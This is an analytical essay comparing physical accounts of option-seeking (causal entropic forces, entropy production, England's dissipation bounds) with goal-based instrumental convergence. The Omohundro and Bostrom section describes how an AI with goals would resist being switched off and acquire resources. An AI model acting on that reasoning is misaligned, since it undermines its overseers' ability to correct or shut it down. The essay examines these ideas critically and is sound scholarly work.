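# Option-seeking behaviour: a law of physics or a consequence of having goals

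## The two explanations and the terms they use

Option-seeking is behaviour that keeps many future states or courses of action within reach. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) simulated a cart that slides along a track with a pole hanging from it on a hinge. When they applied a particular kind of push to the cart, it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, although nobody had assigned it that goal. Balancing keeps more futures open because an upright pole can easily move to any other angle, while a hanging pole takes work to move anywhere.

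Researchers explain option-seeking behaviour in two ways. The physical explanation is that it follows from something like the laws of thermodynamics, and that intelligence arises from it. The goal-based explanation is that agents seek options because having them helps achieve most goals. If option-seeking is a law of physics, intelligent machines will try to control their own futures whatever their makers do, but if it comes from having goals, how much a machine seeks options should depend on which goals it has.

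### Which comes first

Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist who was then at Harvard and MIT, thinks the drive to keep future options open is basic and that both intelligence and goals emerge from it. This reverses the usual story, in which engineers build a very intelligent machine and the machine then tries to take over the world. In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that "we may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong" and that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control all possible futures. He extends the claim to goals in a TEDx talk, which Amara's *A new equation for intelligence* transcribes. Something that seeks only freedom of action will sometimes accept fewer options now to have more later, as a traveller does by going through a tunnel or an investor does by tying up money. According to Wissner-Gross, this is how goal-seeking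 emerges.

The journal article is more cautious than the talk. In it, Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Freer call their proposal a first step and their model of adaptive behaviour "potentially general". But the idea was still in use in 2025, when *On the possibility of deep alignment* described motivation in living things as maximizing entropy under constraints, where the constraints play the role that reward plays in AI.

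The goal-based explanation is older. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009) illustrated the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* with a robot that plays chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play chess will resist being switched off. It will also try to get more space, time, matter and usable energy, because these help with almost any goal. The argument holds even if the robot does not value survival or wealth for their own sake.

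Omohundro also needed a reason to think that advanced systems have definite goals, and he found one in economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste resources, and other agents can exploit it. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults, and in the limit it would act as if it were maximizing a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. This step is weaker than the chess example because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out, an agent that expects to meet no exploiters may lose little by keeping some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

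Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only as means. The thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't say that most people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though they have good instrumental reasons to do it.

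Wissner-Gross's reversal mostly answers the science-fiction story in which intelligence by itself produces a wish for control. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom held that view. In Bostrom's account, the wish comes from the final goal, and intelligence only makes an agent more likely to notice which means would serve that goal. The reversal does conflict with a second thesis in Bostrom's paper, the orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this thesis, a highly intelligent agent could want only to calculate digits of pi and care about its options only as far as they help with that. But if intelligence is the pursuit of open futures, every intelligent agent has the same underlying final goal, and the orthogonality thesis is false.

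### Entropy, open systems and paths

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit the same large-scale description. If there are $W$ such arrangements, all equally likely, the entropy is $S = k_B \ln W$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, tends to increase. An open system exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, and its entropy can fall as long as the entropy of the surroundings rises at least as much. A refrigerator works this way. The entropy production of a process is the rate at which it raises the combined entropy of the system and its surroundings.

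Animals, computers and carts are all open systems. The second law of thermodynamics limits their behaviour but does not determine it. A cart obeys the law whether it balances its pole or lets it hang. Deriving option-seeking from physics therefore requires a further principle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's principle concerns paths, where a path is one complete course a system might take from its present state to a horizon, the point at which one stops looking ahead. Each possible path has a probability $p_i$, and the path entropy is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is large when many paths are about equally likely. With $n$ equally likely paths, it equals $\log_2 n$.

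A small maze shows how path entropy depends on the horizon. At a fork, the left branch enters a chamber with two alcoves. The right branch enters a tunnel, which leads after one step to a hall with four exits. Suppose a particle wanders through the maze and takes each available way forward with equal probability. One step ahead, the chamber offers two paths (1 bit) and the tunnel only one (0 bits). Two steps ahead, the chamber still offers 1 bit, because the alcoves are dead ends, but the tunnel offers four paths, or 2 bits. So a force toward higher path entropy pushes the particle left if the horizon is one step and right if it is two.

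The result also depends on what counts as a different future. Suppose the four exits all open onto one lawn, and the description of the maze records only that the particle is on the lawn. Then the tunnel has a single path at both horizons, and the force always points left, even though the maze has not changed.

### Choice and goals

The same maze can model a decision when it is described as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The states are the places in the maze, the actions are the moves between them, and each move from a given place always leads to the same next place. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state.

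Suppose the reward is 1 at one of the maze's six end points (two alcoves and four exits) and 0 everywhere else. If the reward is at an exit, the best policy is to go right, into the tunnel. If it is in an alcove, the best policy is to go left. The agent therefore does best by moving toward the place with more options under four of the six possible goals, even though none of the six assigns any value to options. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, an idea that Turner and colleagues later turned into a theorem. The proportion depends on which goals one counts. If the four exits are merged into one lawn, going into the tunnel is best for only one goal in three.

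### Three things "agents maximize options" can mean

The sentence can state a law of nature, a theorem about agents with goals, or an objective that a designer wrote into a machine. Writers switch between these meanings, often within one article, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

A law would have to be true of every system that meets certain physical conditions, as with ordinary entropic forces. A long, flexible molecule, for example, has far more crumpled arrangements than stretched ones, so random thermal jostling tends to pull its ends together. The force is $F = T\nabla S$, where $T$ is temperature and $\nabla S$ is the rate at which entropy changes with position. The pull occurs without anything calculating the number of arrangements. A thermometer measures $T$, and the molecule's mechanics determine which arrangements to count.

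A law of option-seeking should pass the same tests and operate where nothing computes the future. This is hard for the 2013 proposal because a count of possible futures does not physically jostle a cart. In the simulations, a program did the counting. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from learned models of their world. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* likewise reports that a system must predict future histories very quickly to behave intelligently. If an agent needs a predictor before the force can affect it, the proposal describes what certain predictors do but does not explain why evolution, training or an engineer produced a predictor that works to keep options open.

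The law should also fix its own constants. Wissner-Gross and Freer's force has two free parameters, a strength and a horizon. Free parameters are acceptable in a law (temperature is one), but there has to be a way to measure them independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. That looks like the opposite of keeping options open. A defender of the law could answer that the right horizon is longer and includes the animal's offspring. That may be true, but if the horizon can be chosen afresh for each animal, no animal could ever count against the law. Counting options raises the same difficulty, as the lawn in the maze showed, because the law has to include a rule for which futures are distinct.

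The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, considered the complaint that this physics is "made up", since real particles do not obviously behave as if they could look ahead. He replied that physicists have a long and healthy habit of asking what would happen if a system followed some other rule. That is a fair defence of publishing the work, but Ball thereby concedes that the rule is hypothetical, and a hypothetical rule cannot explain why real animals keep their options open.

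A theorem about agents with goals is tested differently. Its proof must be valid, and its premises must hold for the system in question. The system must have goals within the range the theorem covers and be competent enough to act on them. The most telling check is to change the goal while keeping the environment fixed, because a tendency that derives from goals should then change too. An agent rewarded when the pole hangs down should leave it hanging, whereas the push in the 2013 simulation would lift the pole regardless.

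In a later post, Omohundro stated each drive as a conditional. For example, if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then it should try to get more resources. He also acknowledged that the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Bostrom's exceptions depend on the agent's circumstances. Acquiring resources may use up more than it brings in, or competitors may already have taken everything within reach. Modest-looking goals are not reliable exceptions, though. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32, provided it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to do so.

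The goal-based explanation predicts these exceptions, so they are not evidence against it. They do mean that its defenders need to specify which goals and circumstances are common, because a claim about "almost all goals" depends on which collection of goals is meant.

An objective that a designer writes in is the easiest of the three to check, because one can read the program. If the program scores states by their path entropy and moves toward higher scores, option-seeking is its objective. Good performance shows that this objective is enough to produce balancing or tool use in those settings, but not that other systems have the same objective.

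Wissner-Gross and Freer's software, Entropica, fits this description. In the TEDx talk, the narrator calls it "designed to maximize the production of long-term entropy", and less than a minute later says that its makers never gave it a goal. Both statements can be true if "goal" means a particular task. Entropica's makers didn't program it to balance poles, but they did specify what it should maximize. In the Live Science article, Wissner-Gross goes further and says that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". That is true of balancing, but not of maximizing entropy, which led the software to balance the pole.

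*Engines Of Freedom*, a later essay by Wissner-Gross published by Edge, shows how easy it is to confuse the meanings. It begins by saying that intelligent machines will seek freedom, just as intelligent humans do. It then recommends, for safety, that engineers consider building machines to maximize humanity's future freedom of action instead of the machines' own. Engineers can follow that advice only if they can choose whose options a machine tries to keep open, which they couldn't do if a law of physics already determined it.

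## Does entropy production explain life?

A law of option-seeking would have to hold even where nothing computes the future. Entropy production meets this requirement, since a candle flame turns fuel into heat without planning anything. But the second law of thermodynamics doesn't set how fast entropy must rise. Two proposals go beyond it by linking the way matter organizes itself to how much energy it dissipates. Dissipating energy means turning it into heat that can do no further work, which produces entropy. Supporters of both proposals have hoped to explain life this way.

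### The maximum entropy production principle

Sunlight heats the equator more than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of that heat poleward. In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge could not calculate the size of this flow from the details of the weather, so he estimated it with a rule. If heat flows at a rate $F$ from a region at temperature $T_h$ to a colder one at temperature $T_c$, it produces entropy at the rate

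$$\sigma = F\left(\frac{1}{T_c} - \frac{1}{T_h}\right).$$

With no flow, $\sigma$ is zero. A very strong flow makes the two temperatures almost equal, so the bracket shrinks and $\sigma$ is close to zero again. Paltridge chose the flow in between that makes $\sigma$ largest, and his model gave good results for the Earth's climate.

*Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (Niven, 2009) states the general principle that a flow system with many degrees of freedom, under fixed flows or fixed gradients, tends toward the steady state that produces the most thermodynamic entropy. In a steady state, energy keeps flowing but measurable quantities such as temperature stay constant. The principle compares only steady states that satisfy the same constraints. For example, water between a hot plate and a cold one can carry heat upward by conduction alone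 or by churning. Above a certain temperature difference it churns, which produces more entropy. But the principle takes the temperature difference as given, so it does not cover a system that finds more fuel, as animals do.

The physicist Roderick Dewar tried to prove the principle in 2003 and 2005, using a method that Edwin Jaynes had developed for reasoning from incomplete information. Jaynes's method selects the probability distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other would assume information that nobody has. Dewar applied the method to whole paths instead of momentary states, so the quantity he maximized has the same formula as path entropy. His 2003 argument also assumed that more paths are available at higher rates of entropy production. If that is true, high entropy production is likely because most paths have it.

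Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, checked this assumption in a model simple enough to solve. At each time step a fixed amount flows between each pair of sites, and chance decides the direction. Near equilibrium, the entropy of the paths over a time $\tau$ is approximately

$$S_{\text{path}} \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau\sigma,$$

so the number of paths falls as entropy production rises. Coin tosses show why. A strong flow from one site to another means that most steps went the same way, and far fewer sequences of 100 tosses contain 90 heads than contain 50. In this model, Dewar's 2003 argument therefore supports a principle of minimum entropy production.

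Dewar's 2005 paper contains two more derivations. Bruers found that the main one works only close to equilibrium, and that the one in the appendix maximizes a different quantity from Paltridge's. Both rules are called maximum entropy production, but they can give very different answers. Suppose a battery of fixed voltage drives a current through a known resistor and an unknown one in series. Maximizing the heat from the unknown resistor alone, which is the equivalent of Paltridge's rule, gives it the same resistance as the known one, while maximizing the heat from the whole circuit gives it a resistance of zero. Bruers concluded that Paltridge's version was still an unproven hypothesis. Niven later derived a local version, but it depends on an assumption about how the spread of the moment-to-moment flows changes.

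By 2009 Dewar had come to regard the maximum entropy production principle as an inference algorithm, a way of turning physical assumptions into predictions. On that view, a failed prediction shows only that the assumptions left out a relevant constraint. Seleznev and Martyushev (2011), in *Fluctuations, Trajectory Entropy, and Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production*, object that nothing could refute such a procedure, and that an experienced scientist could get any desired result from it. They hold that the principle is a physical one that extends the second law, and they describe how an experiment could count against it. Some systems can settle into any of several regimes under the same driving force. If the regime with the least entropy production proved the most probable, the principle would be false or much narrower than they think.

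This dispute matters because only a physical law could explain why living things exist. A rule of inference helps scientists predict what will happen but doesn't cause it.

In *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, Martyushev and Seleznev (2013) defend the principle but limit its classical form to local relations between forces and flows, such as how much heat flows at one spot for a given temperature gradient. When those relations are put into the equations for a whole system, total entropy production can behave in any way. They suggest that Paltridge's global version worked because his climate problem was close to linear. They also exclude systems whose parts keep their separate properties when combined, which would rule out many machines. Their reason is that a good chemist or radio engineer can design such a system to produce entropy in any pattern.

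Martyushev and Seleznev propose a broader principle for complex systems, which they expect to become basic to biology and economics, and they point to successful applications in biology. But in their 2011 paper they had said that climatic and biological systems are too complex to confirm or refute the principle. If they were right, the principle's successes in biology are weak evidence that it explains life.

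### England's bound on self-copying

Jeremy England, then a physicist at MIT, began with something much better established, a result called local detailed balance. Suppose a system surrounded by a large body of matter at temperature $T$ changes from one microscopic arrangement, $x$, to another, $y$, and gives off heat $Q$. Then

$$\frac{P(x \to y)}{P(y \to x)} = e^{Q/k_BT}.$$

The more heat a change releases, the less likely its reverse is by comparison. A change that releases $10\,k_BT$ is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

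Nobody can track every atom in a cell, so England grouped arrangements together. Let I stand for all the arrangements that contain one self-copying thing (a replicator) and the ingredients for another, and let II stand for all those that contain two replicators. Averaging over the arrangements turns the equation into an inequality,

$$\Delta s \ge \ln \frac{\pi(\mathrm{I} \to \mathrm{II})}{\pi(\mathrm{II} \to \mathrm{I})},$$

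where $\Delta s$ is the total entropy produced, in units of $k_B$, and $\pi$ is the probability of going from one group to the other. Over a short time $\tau$, the replicator copies itself with probability $g\tau$, and the new copy turns back into its ingredients with probability $\delta\tau$. The times cancel, which leaves the bound that England published in 2013:

$$\Delta s \ge \ln \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

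A replicator that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart must therefore produce more entropy per copy than one that is slow or fragile.

England had already applied this reasoning to real cases in a 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*. One was an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts around 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed by the same kind of reaction would need to release at least 16, more than the reaction can supply. England found this intriguing because other researchers had argued on separate grounds that life began with RNA. He also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat for a cell that divides as fast and lasts as long.

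Even if the bound is right, it only gives the minimum energy that self-replication must dissipate. It doesn't follow that matter which dissipates a lot of energy will start to copy itself, even when it dissipates far more than a bacterium, as a bonfire does.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the bound itself fails. He accepts the general inequality for $\pi$ but not the step from there to rates of growth and decay. England considered one replicator becoming two, and Kolchinsky extends the calculation to a population of $n$. Let $s$ be the entropy produced in making one replicator from its ingredients. Going from $n$ replicators to $n+1$ then produces $s - \ln(n+1)$, where the second term comes from the change in concentration. If each replicator copies itself at rate $g$ and reverts at rate $\delta$, however many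 others there are, the population gains a member with probability $ng\tau$ and loses it again with probability $(n+1)\delta\tau$. Putting these into the inequality gives

$$s - \ln(n+1) \ge \ln\frac{ng}{(n+1)\delta}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta} + \ln n.$$

The left side is a fixed property of the replicator, but the right side grows without limit as $n$ increases. No finite dissipation can satisfy this for every population size. So a replicator can't have both a constant rate of copying and a constant rate of turning back into its ingredients.

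Kolchinsky's second argument needs only populations of zero, one and two, so it avoids the possible replies that no population grows forever and that $\ln n$ is small, only about 28 for a trillion replicators. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which a replicator forms from the ingredients when no parent is present. Applied to the loss of a single replicator, the general inequality gives $s \le \ln(\gamma/\delta)$. England's bound gives $s \ge \ln(g/\delta)$. Together they imply $g \le \gamma$, which means that replicators would form spontaneously at least as fast as a parent could make them, and the parent would not be copying itself in any useful sense.

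If a molecule X turns an ingredient A into another X, the exact reverse reaction requires two X molecules to meet, so its speed depends on $n^2$ rather than $n$, where $n$ is the number of X molecules. Real replicators die at steady rates by breaking down into waste, which is a separate process. RNA can break down in both ways. Water splits the chain at a rate of about one link in four years, while copying in reverse can remove a link in as little as a minute if enough of a certain by-product is present. England used the rate for water and assumed that reversal is slower, but no law guarantees this.

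Even where the assumption holds, the bound barely constrains living cells. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. At that rate, the minimum is 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than a cell produces by splitting one molecule of ATP, its fuel. England estimates that the cell actually produces about $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ units, more than 40 billion times the minimum. His earlier result, that the bacterium was within a factor of three of the limit, depended on a way of dying that never occurs in bacteria, in which every peptide bond in the cell breaks within one 20-minute generation.

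### Dissipative adaptation

England's other idea, dissipative adaptation, does not require copying. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) consider matter that gives off heat to its surroundings while an outside force, such as light or vibration, drives it. Some arrangements absorb more energy from a given drive than others, just as a child's swing gains more energy from pushes that match its rhythm. The absorbed energy can carry the matter over a barrier into a new arrangement, and once that energy has leaked away as heat, the matter is unlikely to go back. Perunov and colleagues argue that driven matter should therefore tend to pass through arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from its drive, and end up looking adapted to it.

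Their central equation compares two possible outcomes, II and III, of the same starting state I. In simplified notation it is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{II})}{\pi(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{III})} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{r_{\mathrm{II}}}{r_{\mathrm{III}}} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi,$$

where each $\Delta$ means the value for II minus the value for III. $\Omega$ is the number of microscopic arrangements an outcome includes. The reversal probability $r$ is the chance of getting back to the start when the motions and the drive run backwards. $\Psi$ is the average heat dissipated on the way, in units of $k_BT$, and $\Phi$ is a correction for how much that heat varies. So an outcome is more likely if it includes many arrangements, if it is easy to return from (low barriers make travel easier in both directions), and if reaching it reliably dissipates a lot of heat.

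In the simplest example, a particle starts in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on either side. The drive makes the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together, so the barrier to returning to the middle stays the same from both sides, but the barrier to leaving leftward is lower for part of each cycle. If the undriven barrier is $10\,k_BT$ high, the particle is about 150 times as likely to hop left as right when the left barrier is lowest. The leftward hop releases heat and the rightward hop releases none, so the more likely hop also dissipates more, as the theory predicts.

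They go together because Perunov and colleagues set up the example so that the reversal probabilities are equal. Without that condition, the reversal term can cancel the effect of dissipation completely. For example, a ball balanced on a ridge with a symmetrical top, between a valley one metre deep and another ten metres deep, is equally likely to roll either way. Rolling into the deep valley releases ten times as much heat, but the extra heat only makes the ball less likely to return.

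The reversal term can also be larger than the dissipation term. Suppose outcome II dissipates $20\,k_BT$ more than outcome III but is $e^{30}$ times less likely to revert. If the other terms are equal, III is about 22,000 times as likely as II. This matters for life because organisms have to be durable, and durable structures rarely revert.

In most real systems nobody can tell which term is larger. Calculating the reversal probabilities requires every transition rate in the system, and Perunov and colleagues concede that anyone who had them all might as well simulate the system directly. They also point out that much of the heat comes from cycles that produce no net change, so high average dissipation alone doesn't make an outcome likely. A structure also has to use the energy it absorbs to change its shape, and the new shape may absorb less. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin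 of Life*, reports that this happened in a later simulation by Kachman, Owen and England, where the final states were worse at absorbing work than the ones before them. England acknowledged the problem in 2015 with the example of a goblet, which may shatter under a drive instead of resonating with it. He added that close to equilibrium his account agrees with an older rule that a system settles at minimum entropy production.

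There is some evidence for the effect in non-living matter. Perunov and colleagues describe a simulated chemical mixture whose resonance came to depend on the frequency of the drive, and they cite experiments in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to resonate with it. The case for life is weaker. Perunov and colleagues argue that the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts become the same for self-replicators, because every act of copying dissipates at least a minimum amount of energy. This argument relies on England's earlier bound. If Kolchinsky is right, the minimum for a bacterium is tiny, and it dissipates so much more for biological reasons.

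### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, including in AI, and opposes heavy regulation of it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a post on the newsletter of a leading member who writes as Beff Jezos, bases this programme on England's work. The post claims that futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy are exponentially more likely. It describes evolution as a special case of this, and intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation because it finds patterns that help an organism get resources. It says companies, states and markets continue the process on a larger scale. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations.

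The physics does not support this chain of claims. The word "exponentially" is correct only for outcomes that are equal in the other terms of England's ratio, and the post gives no reason to assume this of a galactic civilization and a lifeless galaxy. England's set-up also requires surroundings that absorb heat and an outside drive that supplies energy. The universe as a whole has neither, because nothing exists outside it.

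A universe that favoured whatever makes the most entropy would also favour black holes over civilizations. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has tens of billions of times as much entropy as the Sun's light could produce over ten billion years, even if a civilization captured all that light and released its energy as heat at the temperature of deep space.

Even a true account of where the universe is heading would not show that anyone should help it get there. A commenter under the post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The doctor could be right about the biology, and the conclusion would still be absurd. An accelerationist may answer that the destination is certain and only the speed is open, but they would then need a reason to prefer one speed over another, and physics doesn't provide one.

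The movement has a better argument, which doesn't rely on the will of the universe. Parts of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argue that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe, or wants life to last, has reason to look for energy beyond the Earth and to let many approaches compete. The post cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. People can dispute how well this applies to AI, where one bad variant might do irreversible harm. But the argument treats energy and variety as means to something the speaker already wants, much as staying switched on was a means for Omohundro's chess-playing robot, so it doesn't need to derive values from physics or rely on England's thermodynamics.

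### Producing entropy and keeping options

A more recent proposal gives dissipation a different role. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat. Fagan extends the principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, and then defines intelligence as an efficiency,

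$$\chi = \frac{W}{I}.$$

Here $I$ is the information the agent irreversibly processes, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and $W$ is the goal-directed work it brings about. To find $W$, Fagan adds up the dissipation throughout the region the agent can affect, subtracts what would have occurred if the agent had stayed passive, and then keeps only the part relevant to the agent's goal.

Without that last step, a person who dropped a match into a fuel depot would score very high, because one small decision would set off an enormous amount of dissipation. But Fagan describes the goals as "externally specified", so the theory can measure how efficiently an agent pursues a goal, but the goal has to come from outside the theory.

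The fuel depot also shows that a principle of maximum entropy production, even if it were true, would not be a principle of option-seeking. Suppose a village has ten barrels of oil and uses one a day, for heating, transport or pumping water. Over ten days it can spend the oil in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways, or about 15.8 bits of path entropy if all are equally likely. If the depot burns down on the first morning, only one way is left. The total entropy produced is roughly the same in both cases, since nearly all the energy in the oil ends up as waste heat, but the fire produces it far faster, so a village that maximized its entropy production on the first day would burn the depot.

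Choosing a longer horizon could preserve the link between entropy production and keeping options open, but only by treating options as a means to later dissipation. A village that keeps its oil, for example, might use some of it to drill for more, and so dissipate more over a century. This is the goal-based explanation again, with entropy as the goal, and it predicts that the village will burn everything as soon as no more oil is within reach.

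Entropy production and the range of options open to a living thing are easy to confuse because both involve counting possibilities, but the possibilities are of different kinds. Hot smoke has vastly more molecular arrangements than a barrel of oil, but none of them will heat a house. Even at the molecular level, more entropy production can mean fewer possible paths, as it did in Bruers's model. In *Probability as a Physical Motive*, Martin connects maximum entropy production with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's conjecture that living things expand the range of possible next steps as rapidly as they can. Martin treats both as cases of nature moving toward possibilities, though he offers this as a conceptual model, not a testable hypothesis.

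Living things can also keep their options open by dissipating less energy. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years, producing almost no entropy, and still germinate when food arrives.

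## The causal entropic force

Entropy production doesn't measure how many futures are open, so a principle of option-seeking needs a different quantity. Wissner-Gross and Freer start from maximum entropy production and describe their proposal as a version in which a system maximizes entropy production from now until a time horizon, instead of greedily at each instant. But their formula measures how evenly probability spreads over the paths the system might take, not how much heat the system will give off.

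### From states to paths

Written out in full, the ordinary entropic force, which pulls together the ends of a long molecule, is

$$F(X_0) = T\,\nabla_X S(X)\big|_{X_0}.$$

Here $X$ is a large-scale description of the system, such as the distance between the molecule's ends, and $X_0$ is its present value.

Wissner-Gross and Freer make two substitutions. They replace the microscopic arrangements that ordinary entropy counts with whole paths $x(t)$, which run from now to the horizon $\tau$. They also replace the large-scale description with the system's present state $x(0)$, so that all paths with the same starting point belong together. The path entropy of a starting point is then

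$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

This is the same path entropy as in the maze example, except that an integral over all possible paths replaces the sum and Boltzmann's constant replaces bits as the unit. The probabilities take into account everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. The causal entropic force is

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}.$$

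The constant $T_c$, called the causal path temperature, sets how strongly the force pushes the system toward states with more diverse futures. Doubling $T_c$ doubles the force. The only other free parameter is the horizon $\tau$.

The force vanishes in three cases. The first is a system whose dynamics are the same everywhere, such as a particle in endless empty space, because no position offers more possible futures than any other. The second is a horizon of zero, which leaves no futures to compare. The third is a deterministic system in deterministic surroundings, because each state then leads to exactly one path, with probability 1, and $\ln 1 = 0$. The futures in $S_c$ are therefore things that might happen to a system by chance, rather than courses of action it can choose from.

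The simulations therefore need a source of chance. Wissner-Gross and Freer connect the parts of the system that feel the force to a heat bath at temperature $T_r$, which gives them random kicks at short, regular intervals. The kicks are Gaussian, meaning that their sizes follow a bell curve centred on zero, so a kick to the left is as likely as an equal kick to the right. Under these assumptions, the force on a coordinate $j$ becomes

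$$F_j = -\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t),$$

where $f_j(0)$ is the first kick on each path. The idea is to imagine many random futures, note which way each one began, and push in the directions that lead to the most diverse futures. The diversity covers every part of the system, including parts that feel no force, so a force on a cart can respond to what the pole might do.

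Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, pointed out that he had published very similar equations in 2004, in a model that treats moving particles as an elastic body. This dispute over credit doesn't affect whether the force does what its inventors say.

### The four simulations

The simplest simulation put a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, from which random motion can take it along the most varied paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare this with ordinary diffusion. The average position of a diffusing particle also drifts to the centre, because the particle could end up anywhere in the box, but its most likely position stays where it started.

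In the cart-and-pole simulation, the force acted only on the cart, which swung the hanging pole up and kept it upright. Whirling the pole would also have brought it to every angle, but would have committed it to one direction of rotation and so narrowed the range of possible angular momenta. Earlier researchers had shown that random jiggling can help to stabilize a pole that is already upright. In this simulation, taking future noise into account was enough for the program to raise the pole from below.

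The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool puzzle, which resembles tests given to chimpanzees and crows, a large disc stands for the animal. One small disc sits inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lies outside. The force acted only on the large disc, which knocked the outer disc into the tube, where it hit the inner disc and released it. The large disc could then push the released disc directly, which opened up many paths that had been unavailable while the small disc was stuck.

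In the cooperation puzzle, two large discs sit in separate compartments, each with a light disc that serves as a handle. A string connects the handles and winds around a movable bar that carries a target disc. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and friction so that pulling both ends of the string together moved the target much more than pulling one end or pulling the two at different times. They also started the large discs from unequal positions, so that bad timing would pull the string away from one of them. A separate force acted on each large disc. The discs lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the target within reach.

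Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems when two conditions held. The energy $k_BT_c$ had to exceed the typical energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

Raising a uniform pole that weighs 100 grams and is one metre long takes about one joule. For $k_BT_c$ to exceed that, $T_c$ must be above $7\times10^{22}$ kelvins, whereas the centre of the Sun is at about $1.5\times10^{7}$. So $T_c$ can't be the temperature of the cart, the air or anything else in the room. The horizon would need to be about a second. An ordinary controller for this pole would have similar requirements, a strong enough motor and a long enough planning horizon, so the two conditions are not special evidence for an entropic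 force.

### Kappen's objection

Hilbert Kappen, a neurophysicist at Radboud University, argued in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013) that the formula cannot produce the behaviour in the simplest examples because the force it gives is exactly zero. He considered a system that moves in small time steps. At each step, the system follows a rule of motion, however complicated, and receives a random Gaussian kick.

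If the next state depends only on the present one, path entropy is a sum of contributions from the separate steps:

$$S(x_0) = s_0(x_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\int q(x_t\,|\,x_0)\,s_t(x_t)\,dx_t.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $q(x_t|x_0)$ is the probability of being at $x_t$ after $t$ steps, and $s_t(x_t)$ is the uncertainty that one more step adds from there. For a Gaussian kick in one dimension,

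$$s_t = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi\nu) + \tfrac12,$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the kick, a measure of its typical size. Nothing else about the state enters this expression. If the kicks have the same variance everywhere, every step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is, the total doesn't depend on $x_0$, and its slope is zero.

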